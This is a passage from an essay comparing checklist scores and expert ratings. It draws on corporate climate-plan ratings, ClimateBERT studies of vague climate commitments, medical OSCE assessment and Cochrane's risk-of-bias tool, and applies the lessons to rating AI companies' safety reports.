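| Poor | Very poor | PepsiCo, Shein, Toyota |
| Very poor | Very poor | JBS |

None of these companies did better on integrity than on transparency, and the two ratings never differ by more than one level. The rank correlation between them, allowing for ties, is about 0.85.

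This close agreement has at least two possible causes. Companies with better plans have more reason to publish them. The raters also can't give credit for a plan they can't see, so the second rating partly repeats the first. They warn that a poor rating may mean only that they had too little information to confirm good practice.

The gap is wider within single companies. Hans and colleagues rated the emissions reporting of only two of the 20 companies as reasonable. One was the clothing company lululemon, whose emissions reduction targets they rated as poor, two levels lower. One reason is that lululemon's 2030 target is for emissions relative to profit. A company that halves its emissions per dollar of profit while doubling its profit emits as much as before. Anyone can identify this weakness in the target from lululemon's reporting, which is a point in favour of disclosure, but they would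 not learn of it from a rating of the reporting alone.

Mars's emissions report, by contrast, gives no figures for past years, yet its 2030 target of halving emissions from 2015 levels got the highest rating. Its overall integrity is still rated poor, partly because it has no targets on food waste, fertiliser or plant-based protein, which Hans and colleagues consider essential for a food company. Even when a rating measures substance, a poor overall score can hide a strong result on one element.

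### Measuring cheap talk in annual reports

The ratings above depend on people reading documents, but Bingler and colleagues trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to detect vague wording on a much larger scale. *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2022) first applied it to companies that supported the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, which issued voluntary recommendations on what to tell investors. The paper concluded that this support was mostly cheap talk, and that companies tended to report the information that mattered least.

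For a second study, they used 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 by companies in the MSCI World index, a list of large firms in rich countries. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments*, compare precise with imprecise climate commitments. The software finds the passages in which a company commits itself to something and sorts them into specific and unspecific ones. The measure of cheap talk is then

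unspecific commitments / all commitments

A report that makes commitments in 20 passages, 14 of them unspecific, would score 0.7. "We aim to reduce our footprint" would count as unspecific, but "we will cut emissions from our factories by 40% between 2019 and 2030" would not.

IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reported that companies targeted by Climate Action 100+ had lower levels of cheap talk. Voluntary disclosure frameworks were not associated with lower levels. An earlier version of the study, *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions* (Leippold, Bingler and colleagues, 2022), describes such frameworks as still "susceptible" to cheap talk.

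A plausible reason is that investors who meet with a company can ask what a vague sentence means, while a company that joins a voluntary framework decides for itself how to answer. But Climate Action 100+ chose its targets for their high emissions, so these companies may write more precisely for other reasons, such as pressure from regulators.

The study also compared the disclosures with measures from outside the documents. Companies with more cheap talk tended to have higher emissions and more reputational risk, according to a summary of *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*. This correlation does not show that any particular company with vague wording is a polluter, but it does suggest that raters such as SaferAI are right to reward specific wording.

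The measure has limits that would also affect ratings of AI documents. A company can break a specific commitment, and the commitment can be trivial. For example, a company with ten vague commitments could lower its score from 1.0 to 0.5 by adding ten precise ones about office lighting. A company whose only commitment is vague scores 1.0, the same as one that fills fifty pages with vague commitments.

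More recently, *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) used language models to analyze the reports of US-listed companies. It found that larger, higher-emitting companies disclosed more commitments and actions than others, but these did not consistently match their numerical targets. It also found that the reports were very similar in style, which makes them less useful for telling companies apart.

### Do better disclosure scores go with lower emissions?

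Studies disagree on whether disclosure reflects environmental performance, partly because they score different kinds of disclosure. One of the best-known studies to find that it does is *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Clarkson, Li, Richardson and Vasvari, 2008). It scored the voluntary disclosures of 191 companies in the five most polluting American industries and compared the scores with official data on toxic releases. Companies that polluted less, relative to their sales, disclosed more.

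The scoring scheme, based on GRI's guidelines, gave most of its points for "hard" information such as pollution figures, which a poor performer would find difficult to imitate, and only a small share for "soft" claims such as a statement of environmental values. The relationship between disclosure and environmental performance might have looked weaker if both had counted equally.

Scores for management have a less encouraging record. In *Are Corporate Carbon Management Practices Reducing Corporate Carbon Emissions?*, Doda, Gennaioli and colleagues (2016) used companies' answers to CDP to examine how practices such as setting targets and giving managers incentives related to later emissions. They found little compelling evidence that the common practices reduced emissions. They said the data might be too poor to show an effect, or the practices might need more time to work. If poor data is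 the reason, a management score could be more useful than it looks, but nobody could show this from what companies reported.

Requiring companies to disclose can change what they do, even if a disclosure score is a poor guide to which companies perform well. The UK has required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions since 2013. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that the affected companies cut their emissions by about 8% compared with similar European companies. This supports CDP's slogan that "disclosure drives action", at least where the law requires companies to report a number that outsiders can compare from year to year.

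Requiring companies to disclose specific data can also reveal large omissions. Six of the 20 companies that Hans and colleagues studied had just reported for the first time under the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which specifies the climate data that companies must publish. Their reports had fewer pictures and anecdotes and more comparable figures. Volkswagen disclosed the indirect emissions of its truck subsidiary, Traton, for the first time. These emissions exceeded 343 million tonnes in 2024, roughly 43% of the group's total, though Volkswagen had not yet added them to its published total.

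Eco-Business' *Misleading accounting practices and irregular disclosures prompt calls to regulate corporate climate* notes that the companies with the best ratings that year were all based in the EU. The directive had been in effect for only a year, so it probably did little to improve their plans. It may have let the raters see good plans that already existed.

### What a second score costs

Separate scores for disclosure and substance let a reader distinguish a company that clearly describes a weak plan from one that describes no plan. CDP's single letter can't reliably show this difference, and GRI did not design its letters to do so. For an AI model report, one score could cover how fully the developer describes its tests, and the other whether the tests justify its conclusion about safety. Readers can already get a rough version of this by reading the Foundation Model Transparency Index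 alongside the AI Safety Index.

The first drawback of close reading is the labour it takes. TPI's management ratings, which rest on yes/no questions, cover around 2,000 companies, and TPI Centre's *Publication of updated TPI MQ data and upcoming fivefold expansion in 2026* (2025) announced plans to cover five times as many. The Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor needed 16 authors to assess 55 companies over four editions, according to NewClimate Institute's *Behind the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* (2026). Close reading would be more practical for raters of AI documents, because only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models.

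Disagreement among experts is harder to fix. Hans and colleagues compared their ratings of five technology companies' climate targets with those of the Science Based Targets initiative, which validates such targets, and MSCI, a financial data firm. The two organizations considered most of the targets to be in line with 1.5°C of warming or close to it, but Hans and colleagues rated four of the five companies' 2030 targets very poor or unclear. For example, MSCI found Meta's targets consistent with 1.3°C, while Hans and colleagues rated them very poor.

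Much of this dispute is about emissions accounting. A company can subtract renewable electricity that it buys on paper, or it can count the emissions of the power grids it uses. Apple's emissions are about three times as high by the second method, according to figures NewClimate Institute found in an auditors' statement at the back of Apple's environmental report. Apple had disclosed both figures, so a yes/no item on disclosure would be easy to score. An expert's judgment of Apple's reduction target would depend on which figure the expert thinks should count.

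A reader who sees only one rating of substance may mistake it for a fact about the company, so raters should publish their reasons and main assumptions. They also need to keep the rating available. MSCI, for example, stopped publishing its ratings of individual companies on its website in the first half of 2025.

The last problem is how to rate a company that has published too little to judge. NewClimate Institute often gives such a company a low rating for integrity, much as the AI Safety Index counts missing whistleblowing policies as zero. TPI leaves its second rating, for carbon performance, blank and writes "No or unsuitable disclosure". JBS and the food company Danone both received this label in 2025, although Hans and colleagues found real strengths in Danone's plans, including a target for methane, and almost none in JBS's. A blank is less satisfying than a grade, and a company might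 prefer it to a bad one. But it avoids treating a lack of evidence as evidence of a bad plan, and the company's low score for disclosure already penalises it for publishing too little.

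## Do checklists or expert ratings measure quality better in medicine?

In clinical examinations, experts' overall ratings measure skill somewhat better than checklists do, though the gap is smaller than early studies suggested. When quality checklists were used to rate published clinical trials, their total scores worked so badly that Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, told its reviewers to stop using them.

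Medicine offers good evidence because examiners have scored the same candidates with both checklists and expert ratings, a comparison still missing for AI reports. Researchers could also check the scores against other measures, such as a candidate's years of training or the quality of a finished operation.

Assessment in medicine resembles the rating of AI company reports only to a limited extent, especially in the case of examinations. An examiner watches the candidate work, while someone who grades an AI company mostly reads what the company wrote about itself. Reviewers of clinical trials are in nearly the same position as AI raters, since they too have to judge work from a report by the people who did it.

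### Shortcuts that lose points

Medical schools often test practical skills with an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates go through a series of timed stations. At one station, a candidate might interview an actor playing a patient. The examiner may use a checklist to tick off each expected question or action, or a *global rating scale* to grade the whole performance or broad aspects of it, such as how well the candidate organised the interview.

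*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 practising family physicians. Each conducted two 15-minute interviews at psychiatry stations. The practising physicians got the best global ratings but the worst checklist scores.

The usual explanation is that an experienced doctor forms a hypothesis early and asks only what would confirm it or rule it out, while a student who has no idea what is wrong asks about everything. On a 20-question checklist, a student who asks 18 of the questions would score 90%, while a doctor who recognises the problem after 11 and spends the remaining time explaining it to the patient would score 55%.

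*The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues, 2002) examined how experts' interviews differ by classifying every utterance in videotaped interviews by 42 people at the same three levels. Questions made up 76% of the students' utterances and 67% of the physicians'. About a third of the physicians' utterances were of kinds that earn no credit on a list of questions, such as empathic comments, information and summaries.

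This only partly supports the explanation. The differences between the groups were subtle, and only their use of summaries differed significantly. The physicians' interviews still consisted mostly of questions, so the physicians may have lost points more for asking different questions than for asking fewer.

A doctor who skips a question may already know the answer, but readers of a model report can't work out how many questions a test contained if the company doesn't tell them, so leaving out such details isn't the same kind of shortcut. Checklists are more likely to penalize a reasonable shortcut when raters count the tests a developer ran. For example, a developer might assume that its model has a dangerous ability and go straight to the strictest safeguards. It would then have less need for another test of that ability, but it would lose points on a checklist of tests.

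### How large is the experts' advantage?

Regehr and colleagues (1998) studied 53 surgical residents, qualified doctors with one to six years of specialist training. The residents performed simulated operations at eight stations, and two surgeons marked them at each one. One surgeon filled in a checklist and then a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating.

The checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training. Adding the same surgeon's global ratings raised this to 71%. Global ratings were also more consistent from station to station. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, they scored 0.89 when given alongside a checklist and 0.85 without one, compared with 0.79 for the checklist. The results were similar when the researchers used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the finished operations, so the global ratings reflected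 more than seniority.

Filling in the checklist first did not make the surgeons' global ratings more reliable or valid. This finding may not apply to the AI Safety Index, whose reviewers read a sheet of indicators before they grade. The surgeons had watched the whole operation, whereas a reviewer may know little about some companies beyond what is on the sheet.

Later evidence is more favorable to checklists. *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covers 45 studies that used both methods in simulations, mostly of surgery and other procedures. The correlation between the two scores averaged 0.76 in the 16 studies that reported it, so candidates who did well on one usually did well on the other. Both kinds of score were also usually about equally related to other measures, such as experience.

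Agreement between examiners was about the same for both, at 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings.

Global ratings were more consistent than checklists across stations (0.80 versus 0.69) and across the items on a form (0.92 versus 0.66), although the second comparison is based on very few studies. Consistency across items isn't necessarily good, because an examiner who likes a candidate may give high marks for everything, and the scores will then be consistent even if they are wrong. Raters of AI safety documentation could do the same for a company with a good reputation.

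Wood and Pugh (2019) questioned the finding that checklists miss expertise, pointing out that it came mainly from two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations taken by first- to fourth-year internal medicine residents. At just one station, global ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally.

The most senior candidates were still in training, however. The shortcuts may become common only after years of practice. If so, a checklist could work well up to a certain level of skill and then penalise people for going beyond it. That would matter when rating AI companies, because raters most want to compare the few that do the most testing.

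The wording and scale of a checklist also matter. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* studied 45 physicians performing heart ultrasounds and found that both the checklist and the expert ratings distinguished levels of expertise. The checklist may have done so because it scored each item on a five-point scale instead of the usual yes or no. Some of the weakness researchers found in checklists may therefore come from yes/no scoring rather than from dividing a performance into parts.

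A checklist can also be a poor measure of quality. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* compared the scores of 144 residents and found a correlation of only 0.19 between the checklist and the global rating. The global rating correlated weakly with residents' scores on a knowledge test (0.27), and the checklist did not correlate significantly with them.

### Where checklists are the better choice

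Most of the favourable results for global ratings come from expert raters. Regehr and colleagues recommend global scales "administered by experts", and their examiners were qualified surgeons rating surgery. Ilgen and colleagues note that checklists especially help raters who don't know the task well, because they spell out what to look for. Someone who has never run a biological test on an AI model can still check whether a report gives the number of questions and the scores of human experts, which are both STREAM criteria. The same person's overall grade for the tests might mostly reflect how professional the report looked.

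Checklists also give better feedback. A student who gets 3 out of 5 for an ultrasound learns little from the number. The checklist in the ultrasound study could give separate scores for technique and for the different views of the heart, while the global rating took less time but gave no such detail. A checklist may still not explain why someone did badly. As *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* points out, a missed item could reflect a gap in knowledge, skill or reasoning.

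The third advantage of checklists is that they make it harder to overlook a missed step that nobody should skip. An experienced surgeon may have good reasons for using an unusual technique, but not for operating with unsterile instruments. An examiner impressed by the surgeon's speed could overlook this lapse when giving a general rating, but would have to record it on a checklist.

Recording the lapse is not enough if the points are simply added up. *Evaluation of the eOSCE for testing clinical skills* describes a veterinary school that gives three points for sterile technique and one for holding the instruments correctly. On a 30-point test, a student who broke sterility but did everything else perfectly would still get 90%. Weights reduce this problem, but an essential step has to be a condition of passing. For AI reports, one such condition might be that the developer tested the same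 model it released.

### Well-reported trials and well-run trials

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group. Three safeguards help to keep the comparison fair:

- *Allocation concealment*: the people enrolling patients can't tell which group the next patient will join. Otherwise they might steer healthier patients towards the treatment they favour, for instance by holding a sealed envelope up to a bright light.
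- *Blinding*: patients, doctors or the people who assess the results don't know who received which treatment.
- *Intention-to-treat analysis*: the researchers count every patient in the group they first assigned them to, even patients who stopped taking the drug.

In *Quality of reporting of randomized trials as a measure of methodologic quality*, Huwiler-Müntener and colleagues (2002) tested whether a well-written report is a sign of a well-run trial. They scored 60 reports of placebo-controlled trials on a 25-item reporting scale and checked each trial for the three safeguards.

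| Safeguard | 23 trials with low reporting scores | 18 trials with high reporting scores |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate allocation concealment | Unclear in all but one | 8 (44%) |
| Adequate blinding | 16 (70%) | 16 (89%) |
| Intention-to-treat analysis | 9 (39%) | 13 (72%) |

The better-reported trials did better on every safeguard, but the groups are small, and the difference in blinding could easily be due to chance. More than half of the best-reported trials lacked clearly adequate concealment, and most of the worst-reported ones were properly blinded. Trials with an intention-to-treat analysis had a median reporting score of 15.0, almost the same as the 14.5 for trials that analysed patients by the treatment they actually took.

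*Assessing the quality of controlled clinical trials* (Jüni, Altman and Egger, 2001) describes two unsatisfactory options for a reviewer when a trial report doesn't mention a safeguard against bias. The reviewer can assume the safeguard was absent, which is unfair to well-run trials with poor reports, or score the report itself, which gives full credit to a biased trial that is well reported. The AI Safety Index takes the first option when it counts an unpublished whistleblowing policy as zero, and STREAM takes the second.

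Some evidence supports treating unclear reporting as a sign of inadequate methods. Jüni and colleagues combined four studies, each covering many trials, and found that trials with inadequate *or unclear* allocation concealment produced odds ratios about 30% more favourable to the treatment than trials with adequate concealment. On average, then, a trial's failure to report concealment clearly was a reason for suspicion, though that suspicion was sometimes unfair.

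Medical researchers know which omissions matter most because they could compare the results of hundreds of trials. AI raters have single cases, such as the sharp rise in Meta's cybersecurity results after better elicitation, but no similar average across many cases.

### Twenty-five scales, three answers

Before Cochrane changed its advice, many reviewers added up points for a trial's quality and used the total to decide which trials to trust. In 1999 Peter Jüni and others showed how much the choice of scale could matter. They used each of 25 published quality scales to score 17 trials that compared two forms of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery. For each scale, they then looked at the high-quality and low-quality trials separately.

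On six scales, the high-quality trials showed the newer form to be no better than the old one, while the low-quality trials showed it to be more effective. Seven scales gave the opposite pattern. The remaining 12 gave similar results for both groups. A reviewer who trusted only the high-quality trials could therefore have reached either conclusion about the drug, depending on the scale.

Assendelft, Koes and colleagues (2000) objected in *Scoring the quality of clinical trials* that the study had used a version of their scale that they had published in 1991 and since changed. But the problem also appeared outside heparin research. *Evaluating the role of quality assessment of primary studies in systematic reviews* reports that, in a review of treatments for head and neck cancer, the number of comparisons that counted as high quality ranged from 2 to 14 depending on the scale.

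A total score can also hide an important flaw. In the heparin trials, total scores were not associated with the size of the drug's apparent benefit. But when the researchers examined three safeguards separately, trials exaggerated the benefit by an average of 35% if the people assessing the results knew who had received which drug. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the result was only just significant (P = 0.046) and the other two safeguards showed no association. Even if none of the three had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be about one in seven.

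### Why Cochrane stopped adding up points

In *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017) give several reasons for avoiding summed scores. The weights are hard to justify. The scales also tend to mix up reporting and conduct, for instance by giving a trial a point for reporting how patients were assigned, whether or not the method was sound. A trial that openly assigned patients by date of birth could earn that point, although anyone enrolling patients could predict the next assignment. The Jadad scale, one of the most popular, didn't cover allocation concealment.

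Cochrane began work on a replacement in May 2005, when 16 statisticians, epidemiologists and reviewers met for three days, and published it in February 2008. Higgins, Altman and colleagues (2011), in *The Cochrane Collaboration’s tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials*, describe a revised version. Reviewers consider each source of bias separately, write down the relevant facts, with quotations where possible, and then judge the risk to be low, high or unclear. At least two people should do this independently. These are four of the seven entries for a trial of HIV treatment:

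| Source of bias | Risk | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers generated the random sequence | Low | A quotation names the software procedure they used |
| Allocation concealment | Unclear | A statistical centre created the list, but the reviewers found no further description |
| Blinding of patients and researchers | High | Everyone knew who was receiving what |
| Missing data | Low | The analysis left out 5 of 139 patients, which the reviewers considered reasonable |

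This is still a fixed list, so reviewers can't forget to consider concealment, but they need expertise to fill it in. A reader who disagrees can see which fact or judgment to dispute. Reviewers mark missing information as "unclear", which serves the same purpose as the blank in TPI's carbon ratings. A reviewer of OpenAI's o3 report could likewise mark elicitation as unclear and quote the company's vague sentence about it.

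To reach an overall verdict, reviewers decide which sources of bias matter most for the outcome being measured, ideally before they start. A high risk of bias from any of these makes the overall risk high. Blinding is essential if patients report their own pain, but it matters much less if researchers count deaths from official records. Similarly, leaving safeguards on during an AI test is a serious flaw if the developer wants to show what its model can do, but reasonable if it wants to show what ordinary users will get.

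Cochrane also changed the question from whether researchers did good work to whether readers should believe the result. Surgeons know which operation they are performing, so even the best possible trial of surgery may be biased. An AI company could likewise use the best tests available and still not know whether its model is dangerous.

The new method takes more work. Of 187 reviewers surveyed, 88% needed more than ten minutes per trial, and 7% needed more than an hour. Still, 83% considered the time acceptable.

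Reviewers who ask researchers for details missing from an article may get untrue answers. Higgins and colleagues cite a survey in which 43% of 104 researchers said that the people analysing their data had been blinded, although only 3% of the corresponding articles reported this. They doubt that the answers were true, and recommend asking researchers to describe what they did instead of asking about specific safeguards by name. Raters who send questionnaires to AI companies could do the same, so that a company has to describe its outside testing instead of ticking "yes".
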